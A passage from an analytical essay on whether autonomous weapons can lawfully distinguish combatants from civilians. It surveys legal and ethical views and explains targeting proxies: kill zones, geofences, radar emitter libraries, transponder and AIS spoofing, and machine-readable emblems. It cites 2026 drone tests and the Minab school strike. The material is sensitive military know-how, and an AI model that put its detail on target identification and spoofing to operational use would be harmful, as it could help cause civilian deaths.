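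Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite him. He told the ICRC meeting that his laboratory had taken "baby-steps", and that recognising targets in the field and noticing when someone is *hors de combat* were still profound technical problems. He expected that robots would eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, in narrow situations and alongside human troops, but "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until then, and thought armed forces might have a moral duty to use robots if they ever reached that standard.

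### The lawyers' version

In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought they could not tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both worked at the US Naval War College, replied that this confuses whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is. Iraq broke the law by firing Scud missiles at cities in the 1990–91 Gulf War because they were too inaccurate to hit a chosen target there, but firing them at troops in open desert would have been lawful.

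By the same reasoning, Schmitt and Thurnher argue, even a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, provided its users could confine it to that area. Arguably, they would also have to be able to limit it to a set period, because civilians might arrive later. A weapon for killing people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not make that distinction.

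The desert case requires almost no trust in machine recognition, because the location largely identifies the target. For busier places Schmitt and Thurnher rely on sensors, which can measure an object's size, speed and material, intercept its transmissions and watch it for long periods. Software could then turn the readings into a probability that a person is a combatant. Being the size of a child would lower it, and launching a missile would raise it. Commanders would set the level of doubt at which the weapon must hold fire, and could accept more doubt where fighting is heavy. The two lawyers call these examples overly simple and expect the real algorithms to be very hard to write, but they insist that the law cannot demand more of a machine than of a person.

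Marco Sassòli, the Geneva law professor who co-wrote the defence of a flexible definition of military objectives, took a similar position at the 2014 ICRC meeting, but with more conditions. He read the law on targeting as requiring an objective assessment of facts, which a machine could in principle make. He saw clear advantages in using robots if they could perceive those facts as well as an average soldier and if people could predict what they would do, because a robot has no survival instinct and can delay force until the last suitable moment. But he presented both conditions as assumptions. For the time being, he said, it might be wise to limit such weapons to intense fighting against declared enemy forces, where nobody needs to weigh harm to civilians, though even there the weapons would have to recognise surrender.

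### A 2025 restatement

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, sees identification in wars between regular armies as mostly a matter of recognising objects, such as a tank or an enemy uniform. He thinks surrender is often recognisable too, without having to infer what the soldier is thinking. The law protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, and people usually do that by putting down their weapons and raising their hands.

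Civil wars are harder because fighters may wear no uniform. Wood concedes that when no fighting is going on, telling them from civilians is practically impossible for a machine, but he says it is for human soldiers too. He thinks both should hold fire until someone takes a direct part in hostilities, for instance by pointing a weapon at friendly troops. This rule would miss a lookout, or someone directing mortar fire by phone. Wood accepts this and suggests that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence.

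In places he makes identification sound easier than it is. He writes that many weapons aimed at equipment require no hard choices, partly because military aircraft fly much faster than airliners and carry IFF. But military transport planes fly at about the same speeds as airliners, and the lack of an IFF reply proves little.

Wood's most provocative example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries inside. The attacker can drop a bomb that will kill everyone in the building or send in an armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood supposes that it will kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians. He argues that because the headquarters is important enough to justify the bomb, the law requires the attacker to use the drone instead.

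The obvious objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks, and the person who launched the drone was attacking the headquarters. On this view, misidentifying the cleaner is a form of incidental harm. If the reply works, it is because the attacker could lawfully have destroyed the building with everyone in it. Suppose the same drone flies down a street looking for people with guns. A cleaner's death there would not be incidental to an attack on a larger target, and the error rate that seemed merciful in the headquarters would mean the drone was targeting civilians carrying objects it mistook for guns.

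### Military objects in places without civilians

John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed in the 2000s that machines should target other machines and people should target people, which would avoid the hardest identifications. An armed robot would automatically find and destroy the enemy's weapons, not the people using them. It might first use non-lethal means to persuade those people to abandon their weapons. Canning treated mistaken identity as a safety problem, asking how a machine would tell a cruise ship from a warship, or merely angry people from a determined enemy.

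His proposal makes the recognition task much simpler. The machine can identify a missile launcher without judging what its crew intends, and it no longer has to work out whether someone is a fighter. But tanks usually have people inside them and rifles are often in someone's hands, so the machine faces that problem again if people refuse to abandon them. It also has to determine whose weapon it has found, since many armies use the same models. The proposal works best for targets that have nobody on board and are almost certainly hostile, such as a missile flying towards a ship.

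In 2021 the ICRC asked states to agree on binding rules that draw a similar line between people and objects, but with many more restrictions. It recommended:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- limits on all the others, covering the type of target, the length and area of the mission, the number of strikes, the presence of civilians, and human supervision.

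The legal argument for separating people from objects is mainly about how quickly their status changes. A warship that is a military objective when a commander launches the weapon will almost certainly still be one an hour later. A van that soldiers were using may be back with its owner by then, and an identical van beside it may never have carried a soldier. A person's status can change in seconds, and the change can take many forms, because civilians take part in hostilities in very different ways and soldiers react differently to being wounded. The ICRC therefore doubts that anyone could write a standard target profile for a lawful human target.

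It also draws on existing military practice. In 2021 most autonomous weapons operated autonomously only for short periods, and many stayed in one place. Users kept civilians away with fences or warnings, or chose places such as the high seas far from shipping lanes. A human operator almost always watched and could step in. A good safety record under those conditions is weak evidence of how the same software would perform in a town, where cars and buses might match a profile meant for military jeeps.

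The ICRC and the American lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher both accept that an autonomous weapon can be lawful against military equipment in an empty place. Schmitt and Thurnher think existing law confines crude weapons to such places. The ICRC fears that technology and military demand are pushing autonomous weapons towards cities, longer missions and human targets, and wants a treaty to stop this.

Even a perfect sensor would answer only part of the ICRC's case against using autonomous weapons to target people, because the ICRC also objects on ethical grounds. A person can decide not to kill even when the law allows it, and the ICRC argues that a machine process removes that chance of restraint and reduces a human life to data.

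### The case that proxies cannot settle who may be attacked

Maya Brehm goes further in *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note for Article 36. She writes that detecting a firearm is not enough to class the person holding it as a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Most of the clues in a fusion system are on that list, so in her view more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Deciding whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities or is *hors de combat* requires judging that person's circumstances, and Brehm doubts that anyone can encode this in an algorithm.

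Her evidence comes from signature strikes, in which American drone operators attacked unidentified people because their observed pattern of life matched a profile. People took part in every stage of those attacks, so the weapons were not autonomous, but the strikes relied on the same inference from a person's features to their status. Critics objected that the profiles fitted the legal categories poorly and worked particularly against civilian men of "military age". An autonomous weapon with a similar profile would have the same fault, and there would be no operator to notice it.

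Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, made an earlier version of this argument that relied more on the state of the technology. Schmitt and Thurnher quote his judgment, from about 2011, that sensors and software "can just about tell us that something resembles a human, but little else". Machine vision has improved so much since then that this is no longer true. Sharkey's more basic worry was that machines lack common sense. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who has studied how people interact with machines since the 1980s, built on that concern. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has raised similar doubts about whether a machine could recognise surrender.

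Suchman (2016) argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that the basic problem is the lack of a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. The law defines civilians only by what they are not. A camera can search for a helmet, but the absence of a status has no visible feature to search for.

Suchman also argues that no rule, including a military one such as "attack only combatants", fully describes the situations it applies to. Soldiers close that gap by interpreting what is happening around them. A machine, she argues, needs its designers to specify in advance and unambiguously which conditions call for which action. In her view, machine learning does not remove this need, because the software still depends on data in formats that someone chose beforehand.

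AI models can now describe a scene they have never encountered and answer questions about it without anyone having written a rule for that scene, so her 2016 statement that researchers had made no progress towards this kind of awareness would be hard to defend today. But a fluent description can still be wrong, and some of the facts that matter are not in the image. For example, no camera image records whether a man with a rifle belongs to an armed group or guards a warehouse, however well the software interprets it.

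### The reply that soldiers use proxies too

Soldiers also have to infer legal status from the clothing, weapons and movements they see. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that pilots routinely fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see, and a closer look does not always help. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Wood adds that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. Infantry clearing a trench can often tell that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, and must then spare him, but the pilot of a fast jet attacking the same trench usually cannot tell.

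This defeats the broadest form of the argument. If observable features could never justify an attack, no soldier could lawfully shoot at a stranger. But a narrower form still holds, because a weapon can respond only to the kinds of evidence its designers equipped it to collect and use. A soldier can notice something no one anticipated, ask an interpreter, or decide that a particular killing would serve no purpose.

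The objection to proxies is stronger against robots that do the work of infantry than against weapons that do the work of a distant gunner. A soldier searching a house has many ways to find out more about the person in the next room, and a machine would have to match them. A pilot looking at a blip on a radar screen has few ways to learn more about the target, so much less might be lost if a long-range missile chose its own.

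Brehm calls the promise that better technology will solve the problem an "imaginary techno-fix" and gives Arkin's governor as the prime example. The label is a little unfair to the governor, which existed as a prototype, but it does fit the reliable perception that Arkin assumed the prototype would have.

Her other reply also affects the ICRC's proposals. One way to manage a weapon that cannot recognise civilians is to move civilians out of the area. Article 36 warns that anyone who remains may then have to show that they are not a target, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. This hardly matters at a fenced military compound, but it matters a great deal in a district whose inhabitants have been ordered to leave, because the old and the sick are often the ones who stay.

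### Where they disagree

The three positions read the same clues very differently when the possible target is a person.

| Clue | Machines could match soldiers | Only some objects, in some places | Proxies cannot settle status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | An area without civilians can make even a crude weapon lawful | Keeping weapons away from civilians reduces the risk but does not justify targeting people | Being in a danger zone does not make anyone a target |
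| Behaviour | Aiming at troops can show direct participation, and raised hands can show surrender | People act in too many ways, and change too fast, for a standard profile | Its meaning depends on a context that no rule fully describes |
| Possession | A uniform is often enough between regular armies, and a weapon is evidence | Reliable mainly when the object itself is the target, as with a warship | A firearm is not enough, even with other clues |

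The three views are much closer on some military objects. Even Suchman sets aside defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an unmanned device posing an imminent threat, so a ship's gun that shoots down missiles is largely outside the dispute. The argument is mostly about people and the vehicles and buildings that both soldiers and civilians use.

**Accuracy in the field.** Suchman borrows a distinction from the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the software planned for American missile defence in the 1980s. Software is *correct* if it does what its specification requires, and *reliable* only if the specification also suits the conditions in which the software is used. Simulations can show that software is correct, as Arkin's did for two scenarios. Showing that it is reliable takes repeated trials in realistic conditions or experience in actual use, and Suchman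 thinks neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly effects. Wood would let commanders use a weapon if it is predictable enough for the mission, but they can know that only from the kind of evidence that Suchman says cannot be obtained.

Arkin, Schmitt and Thurnher judge autonomous weapons against human soldiers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the ICRC meeting that in practice people would hold machines to a much higher standard, as they do with technology in general. The ICRC rejects comparing humans with machines, because people are responsible in both cases. It would instead compare people who use ordinary weapons on targets they choose with people who use autonomous weapons on targets they do not specifically choose. It concludes that autonomy makes it harder to foresee and limit the effects of an attack.

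That is a better comparison, but it does not automatically support the conclusion. Wood compares two weapons in this way in his headquarters example, and the autonomous one kills fewer civilians. His numbers are invented, and the ICRC gives none. Records of mistakes on similar missions would be better evidence than either argument.

The three views differ on who must check a target, and when. Schmitt and Thurnher allow people to check in advance, by choosing the area and setting the doubt threshold. US policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for advance checks. The ICRC wants someone to supervise the weapon while it works, with enough time to intervene. Suchman argues that a person must judge whether each human target is lawful, and that supervision means little if the system moves too fast for anyone to think. Suppose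 a commander sets a threshold of 95% certainty, launches the weapon and watches it on a screen. Schmitt and Thurnher could accept the attack if the threshold and the area were reasonable, but Suchman could not, because nobody has judged whether the particular person the weapon is about to shoot is a lawful target.

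## Whether being in a place shows that someone is hostile

A commander can mark an area on a map for an autonomous weapon and use that area in three ways. The area can limit where the weapon searches, count as evidence about whatever the weapon finds there, or replace all other evidence, so that anyone inside is a target. Soldiers may call the area a "zone" in all three cases, although each use requires something very different of the weapon.

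| Use of the place | What the weapon still has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search limit | That the thing it has found is a lawful target | Drone test in Sweden, 2026 |
| Evidence | Whether other clues point the same way | Sentry guns on the Korean border |
| Rule | Only that someone or something is there | "Kill zones" |

### A limit on where the weapon may search

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which people choose a category, such as a type of enemy vehicle, and the weapon searches a designated area for anything that matches. The Harpy, for example, searches for radar signals. The area's boundary only keeps the weapon from striking things elsewhere, and provides no information about a vehicle inside it.

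A geofence is a boundary stored in software. Some geofences limit where the weapon may fly, and others limit where its target may be. A drone well inside its flight area can detect a vehicle outside it, so a limit on flight alone does not confine its attacks to that area. To apply a limit on targets, the weapon has to know its own position and estimate the target's.

In a Swedish test in January 2026, for example, a drone relied on a map drawn by people, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that article, reports that the drone flew over a snow-covered range, detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle the most valuable and attacked it. People had defined the mission, set the limits and pressed the start button.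 A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not step in.

Scaleout Systems, the start-up that wrote the software, gives a somewhat different account in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). It names another model of drone, lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as the targets, and stresses that the drone needed no network connection. It may describe a different flight at the same site. In this account, the software has five parts, which search for objects, estimate their positions, rank them by a weighted score, fly back to the last known position of a lost target, and steer towards the target. None of them establishes whose vehicle the target is.

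That didn't matter on a test range, where the organisers had put out the targets. In a war, a friendly launcher of the same model would apparently score as high as an enemy one. The people who set the search area would have to make sure that every launcher inside it was hostile, and a launcher's presence there would then be treated as evidence that it was hostile.

A search limit also does little to protect civilians if many of them are inside the search area. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and that the debris killed them. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final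 target. The three civilians died because they were near the drone's path, whatever target the software had chosen.

### Evidence about what is found there

Being in a place is evidence that someone is hostile only if hostile people are more likely to be there than neutral people are. During a battle, a town square may be full of soldiers, but being there is still weak evidence of hostility if half the town is sheltering there too.

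Being at a river crossing can be much better evidence that someone is hostile. In May 2022 a Russian armoured column tried to cross the Siverskyi Donets in eastern Ukraine. The Australian Army Research Centre recounts a Ukrainian engineer's claim that he used a cheap drone to check positions worked out in advance, then directed artillery onto the column. People made all the decisions. The river had greatly reduced the area the drone needed to search, and few civilians would have been at a military crossing during a battle. The drone could also see armoured vehicles, so the engineer did not have to rely on location alone.

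The border between the two Koreas is a more extreme case. It runs through a demilitarised zone about four kilometres wide, and fences, mines and patrols keep almost everyone out. In the 2000s the South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed a sentry gun for the border, the SGR-A1, which combines a machine gun with cameras and software that picks out people. In a 2007 article by Jean Kumagai in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, a Samsung engineer said that a human should make the final decision to shoot, although the gun also had an automatic mode.

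The software detects people but does not identify them as North Korean soldiers. The reason to suspect that someone is hostile is almost entirely their location, and the suspicion is reasonable because hardly anyone has permission to be there. Published descriptions also mention a spoken password, but as with IFF, a wrong answer or no answer does not prove that the person is an enemy.

In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the border fences unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. His nationality, uniform and location all suggested that he was an attacker. Such crossings are rare, so a system that treated everyone there as hostile might record very few errors and still shoot defectors. A guard who has to approve each shot at least has a chance to notice that the intruder wants to give himself up.

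### A rule that everyone inside is a target

In April 1982, during the Falklands War, Britain declared a total exclusion zone extending 200 nautical miles from the islands. It announced that it would regard any ship or aircraft there without permission as hostile, whether military or civil. Such a public warning makes presence better evidence of hostility, because neutral crews have a good reason to stay away. Taken literally, though, the announcement made presence without permission sufficient to classify a ship or aircraft as hostile. The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, rejects that approach. Under the manual, a state that declares a zone has the same duties towards ships inside it as towards ships outside.

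In March 2024 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported a similar rule on land, in "kill zones" that Israeli units had set up around their positions in Gaza. Commanders told the paper that troops shot people who entered, even if unarmed, and that the officer on the spot largely decided where the boundary ran. The Israeli military says it does not target civilians. The testimony does not show how common the practice was, and it concerns soldiers, not autonomous weapons.

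A Ukrainian drone maker has described a test of autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area. *New Scientist* reported the test in June 2026, two years after it took place, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, quotes the description of the result: "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead".

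The claim comes from one developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it, and officially prohibits the use of AI in the last stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware reports that human-piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and that the dead and destroyed were judged to include "a couple of soldiers, one truck". That count depends on what the later drones could see from the air. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video for checking whether an attack was lawful.

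If the account is accurate, the drones worked rather like a moving minefield. They had to recognise people and vehicles, but whoever chose the area had already assumed that any found there were hostile. That assumption might have been well founded on a heavily contested stretch of front, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the drones could have corrected it if it was wrong.

### Why a zone does not settle who is in it

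The clearest ruling on this comes from the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around besieged Sarajevo from August 1994. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him over the shelling and sniping of the city's civilians. On appeal, he disputed the trial judges' description of parts of the city as civilian areas. The appeal judges replied in November 2009 that the law requires attackers to apply the rule of distinction case by case and does not require anyone to label areas as civilian or military.

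In a trial, either side may use the place as part of its evidence, but the place is not enough by itself. An attacker cannot justify shooting someone just by showing that the street was full of soldiers, nor can a prosecutor prove that a victim was a civilian just by showing that the street was residential.

Sari reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons from the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. He argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon is about to attack. When the weapon takes off, nobody knows which person or object that will be. Choosing an area and a category of target before launch can therefore only be part of the verification.

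In her policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm objects that people still inside a cleared area may have to prove that they are not targets. States already require fences and warning signs around minefields, but Brehm expects clearing areas for autonomous weapons to do wider damage, because each such arrangement weakens the presumption of protection for victims of war in general. She also thinks these arrangements lower expectations of new weapons, which ought to make lawful conduct easier than the old ones did.

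People can prove that they are harmless only if the weapon can detect the proof. A soldier can see a white cloth or hear someone shouting that there are children in the house. A weapon whose profile consists of "a person in this area" cannot take account of either, so people there are expected to prove they are harmless but have no way to do it.

The reply that clearing an area saves lives is correct but incomplete. Suppose a district holds 50,000 civilians and 500 fighters. The attacker warns everyone to leave, marks the boundary and watches the roads. Nine in ten civilians leave and the fighters stay, so 45,000 fewer civilians are in danger. The fighting is then likely to cause much less incidental harm, and a commander who could have given the warning but didn't would bear serious blame.

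But 5,000 civilians remain, so a weapon that attacked everyone it found would attack ten civilians for every fighter.

| Civilians who leave | Civilians left | Fighters left | Chance that a person found there is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 90% | 5,000 | 500 | 9% |
| 99% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 500 | 91% |

The rule is roughly accurate only in the last row. Few evacuations of a large district are likely to come close to that, but a small military compound with a guarded fence might. Even there, the 50 remaining civilians keep their full legal protection, and the 91% chance is an average over everyone inside, so it doesn't establish that any particular person is hostile.

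Clearing an area is therefore a good precaution, but it is a poor way to identify who is hostile. Brehm and her critics can accept the same numbers and still disagree, because her critics can point to the 45,000 people who got out and she can point to the 5,000 who did not. The danger is that a commander will issue the warning as a precaution and then treat anyone who remains as hostile.

### People who stay or return

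The share of fighters also changes over time. Some civilians stay because they cannot travel, never hear the warning, or have relatives or animals to look after. Others leave but come back for food or to check on their homes. Suppose that 99% of the civilians have left the district, leaving 500 civilians and 500 fighters. If 2,000 residents then return, the share of fighters drops from a half to a sixth.

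A weapon inside the district would detect only an increase in people. If its software still used the old base rate, it would treat the returning residents as though half of them were fighters. Monitoring can catch this only if someone counts the people coming in and can change the weapon's settings or call it off. A warning sign does much less if nobody is watching the road.

### Errors in position

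A location clue also depends on measuring the target's position accurately. The Swedish drone had no separate distance sensor, so its software estimated distance from how large a vehicle of known length appeared. Scaleout Systems reports that distance errors on individual frames ranged from 0.5% to 5%, but that a weighted average over many frames came within one or two metres of the target's true position.

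Averaging works well for errors that vary from one frame to the next, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the frames share. If interference with satellite navigation shifts the drone's own position by 200 metres, every estimate of the target's position shifts with it, and the average will be wrong even if the estimates agree closely.

The method also depends on having recognised the vehicle correctly. If the software mistakes a van 300 metres ahead for a missile launcher twice as long, it will calculate that the van is 600 metres away, possibly on the other side of a boundary. Because the location estimate depends on recognition, a fusion system that multiplied the two as independent clues would count one mistake twice.

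People make position errors too. In December 2001 an American air controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in his satellite navigation receiver, which then displayed its own position instead of the target's. He passed on those coordinates, the *Washington Post* reported the following year, and the bomb hit them as directed, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

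### Front lines that move

A geofence marks where the commander believed the enemy was when it was drawn. Friendly vehicles advancing at 20 kilometres an hour will be ten kilometres further forward half an hour later, perhaps inside the area assumed to contain only enemies. Refugees may cross the same ground in the other direction.

A radio link lets someone send the weapon a new boundary. But one of the main attractions of an autonomous weapon is that it keeps working when the enemy jams the radio, and then nobody can correct its map. Users can reduce the problem by keeping the area small, keeping the mission short, or leaving a wide margin around their own troops, but each of these also gives the enemy more places to avoid the weapon.

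A target's last known position goes out of date in the same way. When the Swedish drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the stored position and searched again. It kept the time of the last sighting and a confidence score, which Scaleout Systems presents as the basis for deciding whether to continue. This precaution is necessary because a vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 600 metres in a minute. By the time the drone arrives, a different vehicle of the same type may be there, and its location would make it look like the original target.

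### Old records and the strike on Minab

Records of buildings can stay wrong for much longer. A barracks may become a clinic without anyone changing its entry in a target database. An attacker can then measure the position perfectly, hit the intended building and kill people who have nothing to do with the enemy's forces.

Early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The cause has not been officially established, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

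The suspicion of AI centres on Maven, a system from the American software company Palantir that helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

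Maven, which Sari classes as a decision-support system, is not an autonomous weapon. It detects and classifies objects in video, satellite images and other intelligence for human analysts, and a human makes at least one decision between its output and any use of force. The strike is therefore not evidence that autonomous weapons misidentify schools.

The strike on the school is still relevant to autonomous weapons if the reports of outdated intelligence are right. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but a person who checks targets against old records, at a pace of more than 1,000 a day, may simply approve what the records show. An autonomous weapon sent to the same coordinates would have had the same wrong information. It could have avoided the school only if its designers had given it a way to recognise a school on arrival and had let that evidence override the record.

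## Radio emissions, transponders and movement of aircraft, ships and radars

When a radar transmits, it reveals its position and much of its function at that moment, which an old entry in a target database cannot do. The Harpy, which attacks radars, is therefore probably the best example of an autonomous weapon that can identify its own targets. Its Israeli manufacturer, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous" in *HARPY NG* (2025) and lists searching for, identifying and attacking enemy radars among its functions. IAI also says users can launch it without knowing where the radar is.

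The Harpy is a small drone with an explosive warhead. It flies to an area its users have chosen and circles there. A receiver picks up radar pulses, and software compares them with a stored library. If a signal matches a radar on the target list, the drone turns towards the source and dives into it. If the radar shuts down during the dive, the drone can break off, climb and resume its search.

### How an emitter library works

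An emitter library is a table of known transmitters and the limits within which their signals vary. Typical entries include the frequency, the time between pulses and how often the beam sweeps past a receiver. With invented figures, a match might look like this:

| | Frequency | Time between pulses | Beam returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal received | 9.41 GHz | 0.5 milliseconds | Every 2.5 seconds |
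| Ship's navigation radar | 9.38–9.44 GHz | 0.3–1.3 milliseconds | Every 2–3 seconds |
| Missile-guidance radar | 8.5–10 GHz | 0.05–0.2 milliseconds | Stays on the target |

The signal fits the navigation radar on all three measures. Its frequency also fits the missile-guidance radar, so software that checked only frequency could not distinguish the two.

These measurements are good evidence of function because they depend on the radar's job. A simple radar has to wait for an echo before it sends the next pulse, which limits how far away it can measure:

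maximum range = speed of light × time between pulses ÷ 2

A radar that waits half a millisecond between pulses can measure ranges up to 75 kilometres, which is enough for a merchant ship. A radar that watches for aircraft 300 kilometres away needs two milliseconds, unless it has extra processing to sort out overlapping echoes. The sweep of the beam also helps indicate a radar's purpose. A search radar's beam passes over a given aircraft every few seconds, whereas a radar guiding a missile usually has to stay on its target.

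The library can only match signals that someone has already recorded. Modern radars can change frequency and pulse pattern through software, and armed forces keep some settings for wartime so that nobody can record them in peacetime. The Harpy would probably miss a radar using an unfamiliar setting, which is a safer error than attacking the wrong radar. Engineers can widen the limits to catch more variants, but this also catches more radars that nobody meant to attack.

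### What a matching signal leaves open

A missile-guidance radar is a military object by nature and contributes to the fighting by transmitting, so the Harpy drone detects something very close to what makes its target lawful. A rifle is weaker evidence about the person carrying it, since people carry rifles for many reasons. The Harpy breaks off when the signal stops because it has nothing left to steer by. This is a limited legal safeguard, since an enemy radar generally remains a lawful target when it is off.

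Matching a radar signal to a known type identifies the type of radar but not its owner. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so the radar signal alone does not show which side a battery belongs to. Friendly radars can also be mistaken for hostile ones when the two sides use different equipment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American pilot fired on an American Patriot missile battery after mistaking it for an enemy system, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Iraq had no Patriots, so recognising the type correctly would have prevented the mistake.

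Some radars also have civilian uses. In the United States, air traffic controllers and the air force use data from the same long-range radars. Almost every large merchant ship has a navigation radar of a kind that many warships also carry.

Finally, the receiver measures where a signal comes from but collects no information about the surroundings, so a radar in an empty field and one on a hospital roof can produce the same match. The people who launch the weapon have to know that no radar in the area is close to civilians, which is difficult if they are using the Harpy because they do not know where the radars are.

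IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a newer model with a camera and thermal imager alongside the radar receiver. Software that recognised people or a hospital in those images could call off an attack. But IAI also promotes the weapon for striking targets that emit no radio signals, including moving ones. Against those, it lacks the radio evidence that makes the original Harpy unusually good at identification.

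### How neutral aircraft and ships identify themselves

Civil aircraft carry transponders that work much like IFF. They answer air traffic control radars with a four-digit code and usually the aircraft's altitude. Newer sets add a permanent aircraft address and broadcast the aircraft's position about twice a second without waiting for a challenge. These messages are unencrypted, and military aircraft use the same four-digit system, called Mode III, in shared airspace. A civil reply is therefore evidence that an aircraft is following civil procedures, but a hostile aircraft can follow them too.

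Silence is especially weak evidence of hostility where most aircraft are civil. Suppose 2% of civil aircraft and 70% of hostile warplanes fail to reply. A hostile warplane is then 35 times as likely to be silent as a civil aircraft. But if there are a thousand civil aircraft for every hostile one, there are 20 silent civil aircraft for every 0.7 silent hostile ones, so a silent aircraft is still about 97% likely to be civil.

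A transponder protects an airliner only if the people or software controlling the missile receive its reply and use it. Malaysia Airlines flight 17 had a working transponder and was following a civil air route over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 when a Buk missile destroyed it and killed all 298 people on board. A Dutch court later accepted that the people responsible probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft.

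The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's name, identity number, position, course and speed by radio, mainly to prevent collisions. International rules require it on passenger ships and on cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage or more that sail internationally. Warships are exempt and often switch it off.

AIS has no built-in check that a message is true. The crew enters the ship's name and type, and someone elsewhere can transmit messages using that ship's identity. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in harbour at Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who studies ship-tracking data, then found false tracks for nearly a hundred naval vessels.

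A weapon could check the broadcast against other sensors. Radar can confirm that there is a ship at the stated position, and a camera can check whether it looks like the tanker described in the broadcast. A mismatch is a good reason to investigate but poor evidence of hostility. Civilians such as smugglers and the crews of tankers evading sanctions send false identities, and fishing crews switch off their transponders to hide good fishing grounds from rivals.

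### Protective emblems that machines can read

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are meant to protect medical units. Thermal imagers barely show painted markings, so an annex to Additional Protocol I allows emblems made of materials that technical sensors can detect. It also allows blue flashing lights and transponder codes for medical aircraft, and underwater sound signals for medical ships. Its drafters had human operators in mind, but an autonomous weapon could use the same signals.

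Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, have proposed "minimally just" AI, which would recognise protected symbols and clear signs of surrender and block an attack on anything that displayed them. This is much easier than identifying enemies, though most civilians have no emblem to display. If the software overlooks an emblem, the result is no worse than without the software, provided that nobody treats a missing emblem as permission to fire.

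An enemy could put red crosses on an ammunition lorry, although the law prohibits it. A soldier who suspected this could investigate, but software that simply refuses to attack anything marked with the emblem would spare the lorry. A digital signature could make an electronic emblem harder to fake. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, mainly to protect hospitals' computers and networks from cyberattacks. Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich have designed one that attackers can check without revealing that they are doing so. A signed radio beacon on an ambulance would also need protection against someone recording the signal and replaying it from a military vehicle.

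Medical staff may worry that a beacon also reveals their location to hostile forces. In Syria, bombs hit several hospitals whose coordinates the United Nations had passed to Russia to protect them. A machine-readable emblem helps only if the attacker wants to comply with the law.

### Movement mistaken for an attack

Some weapons assess targets mainly by movement. Phalanx, a ship's gun that Sari calls perhaps the best-known automated weapon, searches for approaching objects, evaluates the threat and fires without operator input during the engagement. Its radar determines whether an object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether it could hit the ship, but none of this shows which side the object belongs to.

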